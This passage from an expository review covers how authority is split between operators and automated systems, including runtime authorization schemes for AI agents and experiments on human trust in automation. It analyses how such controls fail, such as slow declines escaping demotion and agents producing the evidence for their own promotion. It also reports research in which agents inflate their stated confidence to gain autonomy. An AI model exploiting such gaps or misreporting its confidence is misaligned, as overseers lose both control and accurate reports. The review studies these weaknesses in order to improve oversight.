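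The full method counts misses and false alarms separately, which can reverse the answer. Suppose a missed failure costs $2,000 and a needless restart costs $20. The program misses 1% of failures and restarts 1% of healthy instances. An engineer misses 5% of failures but restarts only 0.1% of healthy instances. If one check in a thousand involves a real failure, errors cost about 22 cents per check with the program and 12 cents with the engineer. If failures become ten times as common, the figures are 40 cents and $1.02, so the program is the better choice. The two cost the same at about one failure in 450 checks. A rule based only on their error rates would miss this change, because those rates stay the same.

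### When nobody has time to answer

Many designers hold that a human must always have final authority over automation, a principle they call human-centred automation. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that this cannot always be right. His main example is an aircraft whose engine fails during the takeoff run. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, known as V1, and otherwise take off and make an emergency landing.

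The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop the aircraft, and begin stopping it if so. The sensor may be wrong, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki's model assigns losses to wrong and late decisions and compares the expected losses. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the alert is real. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation.

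Designers could instead give the pilot better information. An "engine failure" message means the pilot should abort the takeoff below V1 and continue above it, but a pilot under pressure may get this wrong. The display could show "Go" or "Abort" instead, and Inagaki's model implies that a pilot who keeps authority throughout would need a display like this. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

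Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make a similar argument about cars. The car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. For the warning to prevent an accident, three things have to go right:

P(prevented by a warning) = P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer recognises that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds in time)

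Automatic braking works if the computer gets two things right, while a warning also requires the driver to respond in time. If the computer is right 99% of the time on each, and drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings, then warnings prevent 78% of the accidents that timely braking would avoid, and automatic braking prevents 98%.

That comparison leaves out false alarms, which are equally frequent in both designs but do more harm when the car brakes. Suppose that in a million moments of driving, the car meets ten dangers to which the driver is not reacting, and the computer mistakes one safe moment in 10,000 for a danger. Automatic braking then prevents about two more accidents than warnings do, but brakes needlessly about a hundred times. If needless warnings do almost no harm, automatic braking is worth having only if an accident is at least fifty times as bad as a needless emergency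 stop, which could itself cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan call machine-initiated transfer of authority indispensable for avoiding accidents. Their equations support this if only prevention counts, but whether to install a particular system also depends on its false alarm rate.

In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, the computer made no mistakes, and drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked an unsafe lane change, although it also prevented accidents better than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They discuss a compromise in which the steering wheel stiffens but a determined driver can still turn it. By the same reasoning, the shop's engineers would probably tolerate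 a program that restarts an instance when nobody answers, and resent one that refuses their commands.

Inagaki also describes a combat aircraft's ground-collision system that operates at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. Level 6 is not always best, even in an emergency. In a simulated response to a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, Inagaki and two colleagues found that level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, but level 7 put the least mental load on the operators.

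In all of these cases, people decide beforehand when the machine may take over. Its designers build in that condition, so no one needs to grant it authority during an emergency.

### Learning the level from human feedback

The calculations above need someone to supply the probabilities. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a system that learns some of them from the people who help it. It has four levels of autonomy:

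- A person performs the action.
- The system asks for approval and then acts.
- The system acts while a person watches and can take over.
- The system acts with nobody watching.

An "autonomy profile" lists the levels that the system may use for each action in each situation. Within those limits, the system looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of human help. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) requires that the plan never use a level that the profile rules out.

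The cheapest level of authority may be lower than the highest one allowed. Suppose approving a restart takes $5 of an engineer's time, watching one takes $2, and stepping in when it goes wrong takes another $20. If the engineer steps in 5% of the time, a watched restart costs $3 on average, which is less than the $5 for approval. If the engineer steps in 25% of the time, the average rises to $7, and restarts should require approval again.

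The system has to estimate from people's responses how often they will approve its proposals or step in. To gather this data, it sometimes has to try a new level of authority. If the profile rules that level out, the system must first get a person's permission, a process Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. A person therefore controls every increase in authority, and the system chooses how much of the permitted authority to use.

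In one simulation, a delivery robot crossed a campus with busy crossings and coloured doors. The colours meant different things in different buildings, and the robot had to learn their meaning from people. On its first trip, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By its 150th trip, it no longer asked for approval, and it performed 88% of its actions unsupervised and handed the rest to a person. Learning this one route took about 275 pieces of feedback. When the start and destination changed on every trip, the robot needed about 375 pieces of feedback and 450 trips to choose the best level of authority almost everywhere on campus.

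The right form of oversight can change during a manoeuvre. In another simulation by Basich and colleagues, a car had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The car could ask for approval before pulling out. Once in the oncoming lane, it could not safely stop and wait for an answer, so the profile required a person to watch and take over if necessary.

Basich and colleagues prove that such a system will eventually settle on the best level for each situation, meaning the one that costs least given how people actually respond. The proof assumes that the system keeps encountering every situation, that people would allow each level on the way to the best one, and that people's responses are consistent and eventually stop changing. The researchers also point out that a supervisor who underestimates the system will hold it back. An engineer who approves everything out of habit can cause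 the opposite error, because the system will correctly learn that approval is almost certain and may calculate that asking is not worth the cost.

Another weakness is that the system in the main example gets no feedback once it is promoted to act unsupervised. Before then, it receives approvals and refusals when it requests permission, and may receive an override when someone is watching. If a new release of the shop's software made the restart program unreliable after promotion, the program would receive no signal of the change. The shop could fix this by regularly putting a sample of restarts back under supervision.

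### A rule that promotes slowly and demotes at once

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a rule, TRAP, that can lower authority without waiting for a person. It gives an AI agent a readiness score in each time interval:

score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each input lies between 0 and 1. "Trust" is a number that a monitoring system assigns to the agent, not an operator's attitude. The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. An agent with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20 scores 0.535, which supports level 3.

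The agent starts at the level its first score supports. In each later interval, the rule works as follows:

1. Calculate the new score.
2. If it has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, immediately lower the agent to the level that the new score supports, and set a counter to zero. An agent already at or below that level stays where it is.
3. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the upper boundary of the agent's current level, add one to the counter. When the counter reaches three, raise the agent by one level and set the counter back to zero.
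4. Otherwise, leave the level alone and set the counter to zero.

An agent at level 3 needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.70 to reach level 4. No agent can be promoted to level 5, the top level, because that requires a score of 0.85 and these weights allow at most 0.80. Shihab and colleagues did not fit the weights or boundaries to data.

They tested the rule on 100 simulated histories, called traces, each 100 intervals long. In every trace the agent ran normally for 40 intervals, deteriorated suddenly, and began to recover 20 intervals later. For comparison, they ran the same traces with a symmetric rule, which requires three consecutive observations to lower the level as well as to raise it.

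TRAP cut the agent's authority in the same interval as the deterioration, while the symmetric rule took 2.00 intervals longer. Once recovery began, TRAP took an average of 10.72 intervals to make its first promotion, compared with 17.14 for the symmetric rule. However, TRAP was faster in only 34 of the 99 traces in which both rules promoted the agent again, and the two were equally fast in the other 65.

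The stricter rule, TRAP, probably restores authority sooner because it often demotes the agent further. Suppose the score drops to 0.32. TRAP puts the agent at level 1, but the symmetric rule stops at level 2, because 0.32 is within its margin of 0.05 below that level's lower boundary. The next promotion then requires a score of 0.40 under TRAP and 0.55 under the symmetric rule. An early first promotion therefore doesn't necessarily mean an early return to full authority, which the recovery figure does not measure. TRAP's early promotions also came with less evidence of recovery, since 55.5% of them took place while the trust figure was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% under the symmetric rule.

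### The slow decline

Only step 2 can lower the level, and it responds to how fast the score falls, not to how low the score is. An agent can therefore deteriorate indefinitely without losing authority, as long as it does so slowly.

If a level 4 agent's score falls from 0.70 to 0.35 in 20 equal steps, each drop is 0.0175, far below the 0.10 that triggers a demotion.

| Step | Score | Level the score supports | Level under TRAP | Level under the symmetric rule |
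|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.560 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.490 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 17 | 0.403 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.350 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

At the end, the agent still has level 4 authority, though its score supports only level 2. It has had too much authority for 18 of the 20 steps, compared with 10 under the symmetric rule, which reacts late.

Shihab and colleagues found the same pattern when they spread the deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. TRAP left the agent with excess authority for an average of 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals before recovery, against about 10 for the symmetric rule. When the deterioration was sudden, TRAP's average was 0.8 intervals. In the gradual cases, TRAP did about as well as a policy that never changes the agent's level, under which the excess lasted 15.4 to 19.1 intervals.

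The obvious repair keeps the immediate demotion and adds a second trigger for scores that stay too low. Shihab and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it. Adding the symmetric rule's trigger would reduce the excess in the table from 18 steps to 10. Another option compares each score with the score at the last change of level instead of the previous score. In this example, that would demote the agent at steps 6 and 12 and leave it with excess authority for only three steps. On noisier data, it might also demote agents that are working normally.

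Because the rule usually leaves the level unchanged, an agent's authority depends on its past as well as its current score. Shihab and colleagues constructed histories in which two agents have the same trust, stability, risk and score (0.536), but one is at level 0 and the other at level 3. An operator who sees "level 3" on a dashboard cannot conclude that the agent's current score justifies that level.

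The simulation is good evidence about the rule itself, because a rule that cannot respond to slow declines in a simulation will not respond to them in real use either. But Shihab and colleagues generated the trust, stability and risk figures artificially and ran no agents. The results do not show how often real agents deteriorate slowly, whether a monitor could measure their trustworthiness at all, or how much harm a level set too high would do. The six levels in the study carry no permissions.

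### A ceiling that no record can raise

A rule like TRAP can also fail because its inputs are wrong, and an agent may be able to influence them. A coding agent, for example, often writes and runs the tests that make up its record. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, accept that such evidence may be unreliable and limit how much depends on it. When a user authorises an agent, the user also fixes a ceiling, which is the full set of effects that the agent may ever have under that grant. At any moment,

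active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

where ∩ means whatever the two sets have in common. Suppose the shop's ceiling allows an agent to read logs, restart web servers and move instances between machines. The agent starts with permission only to read logs. After a good month, the software proposes to let it restart web servers and databases as well. It gets the web servers, but not the databases, which are outside the ceiling. Only a new grant from a person could add them.

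Below the ceiling, the agent can lose authority at any time without special evidence, but it needs evidence to gain authority. Swapping one permission for another also counts as a gain. If the agent falsifies its entire record, at worst it gets everything under the ceiling, a possibility the user had already accepted.

If an agent can produce all the evidence needed for its own promotion, a scheme in which agents earn autonomy is therefore only as secure as its highest level, whatever level the agent is at today. A lower level still reduces accidents by an honest but unreliable agent. It protects against a manipulated or malicious agent only if promotion depends on something the agent cannot produce, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature. Zhang and Zhang also warn that authority tends to rise to the maximum and stay there, because evidence accumulates and nothing forces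 it to expire. They suggest withdrawing any permission that the agent has not used for a set number of steps.

The grant can also lapse because the agent has changed. When setting the ceiling, the user also lists the kinds of change that will not interrupt the grant. These can include new models, tools, stored memories and sub-agents, as well as a move to a new phase of the task. If a change is not on the list, the software suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well within the ceiling. An agent that moves from testing code to publishing it may be the same program, but its mistakes now affect other people. After an unlisted change, the agent's old record may still count as evidence, but the agent cannot keep acting on it until someone renews the grant.

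Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed the ceiling if four conditions hold:

- A monitor checks every action that could have a protected effect.
- No action has effects beyond those that the monitor associates with it.
- Sub-agents receive no more authority than the grant allows.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor.

The proof shows that the limit follows from these conditions, but not that any particular shop meets them. Suppose a supplier updates the restart command so that it also deletes unsaved orders. The monitor still classifies the command as an ordinary restart and permits it, so the orders are lost. The proof no longer applies because the second condition has failed. The proof also doesn't help with choosing a ceiling low enough to limit damage but high enough to avoid repeatedly interrupting useful work. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often changes to agents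 would make old grants unsafe, or how often their method would suspend a grant needlessly.

### Grants that shrink and recover

An unchanged agent with a clean record may still need its authority reduced because its environment has changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, handles this by distinguishing valid evidence from applicable evidence. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and still in force, and applicable if present conditions match those when it was gathered. Evidence must be both to support an agent's current authority.

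In Shajari's example, an organisation has tested a trading agent in markets with normal price movements and let it trade by itself. Then the market becomes highly unstable. The test results are still valid for normal markets but don't apply to this one, so the software reduces the agent's authority. It might limit the size of trades, require approval for each one, or restrict the agent to recommendations. If conditions return to normal, or new tests cover the unstable market, the agent can regain its authority up to a fixed ceiling.

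TRAP acts only after signs of deterioration appear, but a rule of this kind can act before the agent makes a mistake. The shop could record that the restart program earned its authority on ordinary days, and require it to ask for approval again during a big sale. But someone has to think of the relevant condition in advance, and something has to detect when that condition no longer holds. If nobody foresaw the problem, as with the shop's ninety-second start-up time, the evidence would still seem to apply.

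A reduction in authority works only if it also applies to actions already under way. Suppose the trading agent gets permission for a large order, and the software lowers the agent's trading limit while the order is waiting in a queue. A system that checks permission only once will still send the order. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a number. The order carries number 41, the reduction changes the current number to 42, and a checkpoint rejects any order with an old number just before it reaches the broker. The agent can apply again under the new limit.

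Shajari built a prototype and ran it through scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced authority when conditions changed, restored it later and rejected outdated orders. These tests show that the software carries out its rules in one domain, but not that the conditions in those rules are the right ones. With a real broker, authority could also change in the instant between the final check and the trade.

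### Why an agent might overstate its confidence

It would be convenient to let an agent act alone whenever it reports high confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that this creates an incentive to exaggerate if the agent's training rewards both accurate confidence and acting without approval. The agent's total reward is

calibration weight × accuracy score + autonomy weight × chance of approval × task reward

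The accuracy score they use is the Brier score, −(reported confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On its own, this score makes honesty the best policy. An agent whose true chance of success is p loses (report − p)² on average by reporting anything else. The second term changes the calculation, because a higher report can win approval. If the agent needs to report at least t to act alone, and its honest figure p is lower, it gains by exaggerating whenever

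autonomy weight × task reward > calibration weight × (t − p)²

Suppose the threshold is 90%, approval is worth 1 point, and the calibration weight is 100. An agent with an 85% chance of success loses 0.25 points by reporting 90%, so it gains overall by exaggerating. At 75% it would lose 2.25 points, so it does better by reporting honestly and asking for approval. The break-even point is 80%, and any agent whose chance of success is between 80% and 90% will report exactly 90%.

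Training that favours high-scoring behaviour can push an agent's reports upwards even if the agent never reasons about the threshold. Ordinary training to complete tasks also unintentionally rewards autonomy if the agent earns its task reward only when someone approves the action.

The three goals in the trilemma are choosing the most useful action, reporting confidence accurately, and acting without approval. When some tasks are too hard for the agent to do reliably, it cannot fully achieve all three. It can choose the best action and report its doubts, but then it must ask for approval. It can choose the best action and exaggerate its confidence. Or it can stick to safe, less useful actions and accurately report that it is confident in them. The theorem rules out only achieving all three goals perfectly. If the approval rule is smooth, a small reward for autonomy produces only a small exaggeration.

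Lovén and colleagues also tested language models by generating several answers to each task and keeping the one with the highest score. They confirmed all five of their hypotheses across 540 configurations and repeated the result on two more families of models. The experiment gives stronger evidence than the proof alone that the effect can appear in practice, though deployed agents may have quite different incentives from those in the experiment.

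An organisation can partly correct for exaggeration by raising the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 90% lets through exactly the agents whose true chance is at least 80%. If the shop needs a true chance of 90%, it has to require a report of 100%. If approval were worth more than 1 point, even that threshold would let through some agents below 90%. The organisation also has to know how training weighted the two goals, and a company that buys an agent probably won't.

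Checking reports against outcomes is possible but slow. Lovén and colleagues use a bound under which about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of ten percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. About 2,400 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of five points.

They propose two solutions. One is to enforce honest reports and pass tasks that fall below the threshold to a more capable person or system. The other is to have a separate critic estimate the chance of success, and to reward the critic only for accuracy. The critic gains nothing from approval, so it has no incentive to exaggerate, but it needs as much information about the task as the agent has. In the shop, a critic that sees only the restart program's summary would be unlikely to detect that the database is overloaded, so it would also need the raw monitoring data.

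## Experiments on whether operators' reliance follows reliability

Formal rules determine what a system may do, but people may still rely on it too much or too little. Psychologists have mostly studied this reliance by giving volunteers an imperfect machine and recording when they use it, check it or switch it off.

### The pasteurisation plant

Several of the early experiments used a simulated dairy, in which the operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. If it comes out between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius, it goes to the output tank. Hotter milk has burnt and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator sets the heating by hand but can either type in the pump's flow rates or leave the pump to an automatic controller.

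Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that operators of a milk plant used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they did not. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Such a fault is irrelevant if reliability means only that the plant processes the milk correctly, but an operator might reasonably take an oddly behaving pump as a warning of worse to come.

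When one function of a component performed poorly, operators also trusted the component's other functions less, but they did not extend the distrust to independent components. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, a later experiment with a less encouraging result, Keller and Rice had 36 people steer a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with its own automated aid. One aid was more reliable, but the results suggest that people did not judge the two separately. An engineer might similarly trust a good web server tool less because their database tool is poor.

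Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the dairy and repeated the experiment with 12 students. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested, 10% too much every time, or an amount that varied randomly around the request. Its display was either accurate or wrong in one of the same two ways, and each student worked with all nine combinations.

Muir and Moray's well-known finding was that trust rests first on faith that the machine will cope with future situations, then on its dependability, and last on the predictability of its actions. In their replication, *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) found that faith was not the best predictor of trust. In Jieun Lee's thesis, dependability was generally the best predictor from the start. The faults also had relatively little effect on trust, which is in tension with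 the earlier finding that any sign of incompetence reduced it. Trust still grew with experience and recovered after faults once the machine ran without errors.

### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with a similar dairy. In the first, a fault did not do all its damage to trust at once. The effect was spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or lasting. Lee and See describe this pattern with a first-order differential equation, which can be written as

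rate of change of trust = (level the present performance supports − present trust) / time constant

The time constant measures how slowly an operator's trust adjusts. Suppose trust is at 90 out of 100, a fault appears that would justify only 60, and each run of the plant closes a third of the remaining gap between actual and justified trust. Trust falls to 80 after the first run, 73 after the second and 69 after the third. If an engineer repairs the fault after the first run, trust instead climbs back through 83 and 86 to 87. The operator therefore trusts the machine too much during the fault and too little after the repair. A twenty-minute network fault in the shop could end before an engineer's trust had changed much.

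Operators can also regain trust in a machine that stays broken. Lee and See report that a lasting fault reduces trust until operators understand it and learn to work around it. For example, someone who knows that a pump always delivers 10% too much can ask for 91 litres to get about 100.

The equation is too optimistic about recovery, since trust may not return fully when the automation improves. Lee and See suggest that this is partly because an operator who has taken over the pump can no longer see how the automatic controller would have done, and so misses the evidence that could correct their distrust. Two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can end up with one using the automation all the time and the other never using it. The restart program has less of this problem while it only makes suggestions, because the engineer sees each suggestion whether or not they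 follow it, but an engineer who switches the program off after a bad week learns nothing more about it.

### Trust against self-confidence

John Lee's second experiment recorded how much operators trusted the automatic controllers and how confident they were in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with each operator's personal bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. A third experiment, with different faults, produced similar results and linked the biases to people's general attitudes to automation. Operators tend to take over when they trust themselves more than the machine, and to let it run when they trust themselves less.

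An organisation makes roughly this comparison when it checks whether a system's reliability r exceeds a person's success rate h. But the operator uses impressions instead of measured rates, and either impression can be wrong. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system modelled on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well. In another, errors by a navigation aid lowered drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't.

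So two engineers in the shop could have the same opinion of the restart program and use it very differently. One has restarted databases by hand for ten years and overrules the program whenever its choice differs from their own, while the other joined last month and approves everything. If the shop trains the newcomer well, the newcomer will rely on the program less even though its record hasn't changed, and this may be an improvement.

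Confidence in doing a task by hand may also matter less as people do less by hand. *The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) compares drivers' trust in automated cars with their confidence in their own ability to monitor them.

### Why a steady record weakens monitoring

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft over four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The proportion it detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

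After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it missed than people using one whose reliability varied. The constant group included both poor and good automation, so constancy itself seems to have contributed to the worse monitoring. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. People could detect the malfunctions, but when they had two other tasks they stopped checking often enough.

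Checking less can be a reasonable decision, though psychologists call it complacency, which suggests carelessness. Lee and See mention Moray's argument that operators may be balancing the cost of monitoring against the probability of a failure. Suppose checking a restart takes $1 of the engineer's time and a bad restart costs $200. Checking saves money only if more than one restart in 200 is bad. After 500 clean restarts, an engineer who began with no opinion would put the chance of a bad restart at about one in 500, and could sensibly check only occasionally.

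Infrequent checking becomes a problem when the program changes. If the engineer checks one restart in twenty and a new release makes 30% of restarts go wrong, about 67 restarts will pass, 20 of them bad, before a check lands on a bad one. That costs $4,000, unless customers complain sooner. The engineer's decision was sound for the old failure rate, but only frequent checking would have shown quickly that the rate had changed.

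As a system's clean record grows, the engineer has better reason not to check its work, so each new approval is weaker evidence for promoting the system than the last. But the zero-failure bound gives every approval equal weight.

Lee and See report that Parasuraman and other colleagues repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, and the findings were the same. This answers the objections that students are unusually bad at monitoring and that the failures in the experiment were unrealistically frequent, and it makes complacency one of the better-supported results in the field.

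### The 70% figure

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of earlier experiments with imperfect diagnostic aids, such as alarms and target detectors. They estimated that these aids tended to improve performance only when they were more than about 70% reliable. Below that, people with an aid tended to do worse than people without one.

The existence of a break-even point is odd, because a person who can freely ignore an aid should never do worse for having it. If people do worse with an aid that is right 60% of the time, they must be following it when they should not, or losing time and attention to it. The break-even point therefore depends as much on how people use aids as on how good the aids are, and it should vary with the task. Someone who is right 95% of the time alone has little to gain from an aid that is right 75% of the time, while someone guessing between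 two answers could gain from one that is right 60% of the time.

Reaching 70% also does not ensure that people benefit much from an aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people on a yes-or-no detection task with an aid that gave its judgement and its level of certainty. The aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3, which makes it right about 93% of the time if signals are present half the time and the aid favours neither answer. Person and aid together still performed poorly, close to the least efficient of the models prepared for comparison. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently. The researchers interpreted these results as strong disuse of the aid.

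The 70% figure doesn't establish when to let a system act alone. At that reliability, three restarts in ten would be wrong. Such an aid may be worth having if a person checks each suggestion, but the shop would want it only to make suggestions.

### When reliability rises or falls

AI systems and other software often improve after release, so it matters whether users notice. An online experiment, mostly with students, tested this with a deliberately difficult task. Participants saw a grid of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, for 1.2 seconds and had to say which colour was more common. An automated aid gave its recommendation first. Participants completed 300 trials in six blocks, and rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in themselves after every ten trials.

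| Participants | Aid's reliability in each block | Trust | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50% | High at first, then fell after a delay | Fell |
| 53 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | Fell steadily | Rose |
| 49 (second experiment) | 70, 80, 90, 100, 100, 100% | Rose for four blocks, then levelled off | Stayed between 80% and 85% |

In the middle row, surprisingly, people said they trusted the aid less and less as it went from useless to perfect. Yet their answers improved along with the aid, so they must have been following it at least some of the time, and their reliance apparently rose as their stated trust fell. A survey of the shop's engineers could likewise give a misleading picture of how much they rely on a system.

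The last row shows a different failure, in which people rejected correct advice. The aid was always right in the final three blocks, so people's accuracy of 80% to 85% means they overruled it on 15% to 20% of trials, although they said they trusted it more than before.

One reason may be that nobody told the participants who had been right. They could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with what they thought they had seen. If a person alone is right with probability q and the aid with probability r, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

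qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

Someone who is right 60% of the time without help will agree with a useless aid on 50% of trials and with a perfect one on 60%. For someone who is right 90% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 90%. The weaker participant barely sees the improvement and will think a perfect aid is wrong four times in ten. If the more self-confident participants were also more skilled, this would help explain another result of the experiment, that their trust followed the aid's reliability more closely.

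The researchers recommend that automation should be about 70% reliable when people first use it, though they say the figure may vary by application. The evidence for a threshold at 70% is thin because the group that began at that level took part in a separate, later experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to start at 50% or 70%. The 70% group also reported lower trust in the first block, despite having the better aid, which suggests that the two groups differed from the outset. The experiment does show that the effects of low initial reliability can persist after the aid improves, at least when people get no feedback.

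### Reliance from remembered outcomes

People do better when they can see whether the automation worked. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues modelled a task in which 16 people each searched aerial images for a target 572 times. For each search, they chose between an automated arrow, which appeared at once but was right only 70% of the time, and a second aid, which was always right but took five seconds to arrive. Cues on the screen gave the age of the automation's data, the number of sensors behind it, or both. The arrow failed, and visibly disappeared, if the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor.

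The model contains no variable for trust. It stores each search as a memory of the cues, the choice, whether the arrow worked and how long the search took. Faced with a new search, it blends the memories that resemble it into an expected search time for each helper, and picks the faster. More recent and more frequently repeated memories count for more, according to

activation = ln(Σ t^(−0.5))

where t is the time since each occasion on which the memory was formed or used. An occasion 100 steps ago adds a tenth as much to the sum as one a single step ago. People have used similar memory models for many other kinds of decision, and Blaha and colleagues kept the standard settings.

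When the arrow was going to work, the model chose it about as often as people did. The model was less accurate at reproducing when people avoided the arrow if they had only one cue. Both people's and the model's numerical estimates of the arrow's reliability were also too high on average. This may be because they mostly chose the arrow when the cues were good, so it was more reliable in the cases they remembered than it was overall. The shop's record has the same bias if engineers let the program handle only the easy restarts.

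Once people had chosen the arrow, they were poor at judging when it was wrong. It was wrong in only about a quarter of the searches where they then decided not to follow it.

If memories fade this way, people should notice when an aid improves. Applying the square-root weighting alone to the colour experiment, with one memory per trial, gives a final estimated reliability of about 84% for the aid that rose from 50% to 100%, and about 66% for the aid that fell from 100% to 50%. Both estimates lag behind the true reliability but move in the right direction, whereas participants' trust in the rising aid fell. The model may still be right about reliance, which did seem to increase in that group. It also assumes that people learn the outcome of each choice, which the colour experiment did not tell them.

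In another experiment, reliance followed reliability after about a minute, which fits the idea that visible outcomes matter. Sixteen people in a driving simulator could switch an automated driving system on and off while a score on the screen showed how they were doing. With cruise control alone, they used a good version 77% of the time and a poor one 43%. When the system also steered, the figures were 68% and 32%. They used the poor versions slightly more than the good ones in the first 50 seconds, then used the good ones more, by a growing margin.

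In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) later used the memory model to predict how trust would respond to disruptions such as a changed environment or an attack on the system. The shop could in principle use a model of this kind to predict how long its engineers would keep trusting the restart program after a bad release.

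### False alarms and misses, early and late

A single reliability percentage doesn't show which errors people experience. Operators learn to respond slowly to an alarm after false alarms, and to keep looking when it is silent after misses. Lee and See report that false alarms did slow people's responses to warnings, but that gossip suggesting the alarm was better than it was could counteract this effect.

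False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, which somebody has to discover. In 100,000 checks, the shop's monitor produces 999 false alarms but misses only one failure, so the engineer will judge it almost entirely by its false alarms. In the flight simulator, by contrast, all the automation's failures were misses. People with the constant routine overlooked many of them, and those they overlooked could not lower their trust.

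The timing of failures also matters. Lee and See note that people who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it when it fails. Jieun Lee's literature review includes evidence that errors early in someone's experience with an aid reduce both trust and use. Later errors can be easier to forgive. In a driving experiment described in the review, the car occasionally asked the driver to take over. Trust dipped right after each request but kept growing over the whole drive.

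An organisation that wants its engineers to use a good program has a reason to delay introducing it until the early faults are gone. But engineers who have never seen the program fail are the most likely to stop checking it. The experiments support both points, but they do not show how many failures a new user ought to see.

### What appropriate reliance would look like

Most of these experiments measure trust on one scale and reliance on another, so it is hard to say how far apart the two are. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) designed a game to compare both with the system's capability. The player and a software robot sort shapes on a conveyor belt. The game first finds the speed at which the player can sort 80% of the shapes alone. The robot, which can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time, then joins in, and the player decides how much of the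 work to hand over. Every 20 shapes, the player reports how much they trust the robot and themselves. The researchers planned to recruit about 100 Americans.

The game also shows why reliance should not always equal reliability. Suppose the player can sort up to 80 of 100 shapes without error, and the robot correctly sorts a fixed share of whatever it receives. With the 80% robot, handing over 20 shapes gives a total of 96 sorted correctly, while handing over 80 gives only 84. With the 20% robot, handing over 20 is still best and gives 84. The best number to hand over is the same for both robots because it depends on how many shapes the player cannot sort, so even a player whose trust perfectly matched the robot's capability would need to take that limit into account.

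### Professional operators and rare failures

The participants in most of these studies were students or online volunteers and had little at stake. In the colour experiment, the most they thought they could lose was a five-dollar bonus. Expertise probably changes the results. Lee and See describe a comparison in which students were more self-confident than pilots and less willing to hand tasks to automation, apparently because the pilots were more familiar with it. Student experiments may therefore overstate disuse among professionals and understate misuse.

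Observations of people at work are scarcer. Researchers watched experienced railway signallers in four British control centres, each for 90 minutes, using an automated system that had been in service for decades. Even on very similar workstations, some signallers intervened much more than others, and those who intervened more also differed from those who intervened less on some measures of trust. Because the automation was the same, these differences came from something besides its reliability. The observations cannot show whether trust caused the difference in behaviour, or which signallers intervened the right amount.

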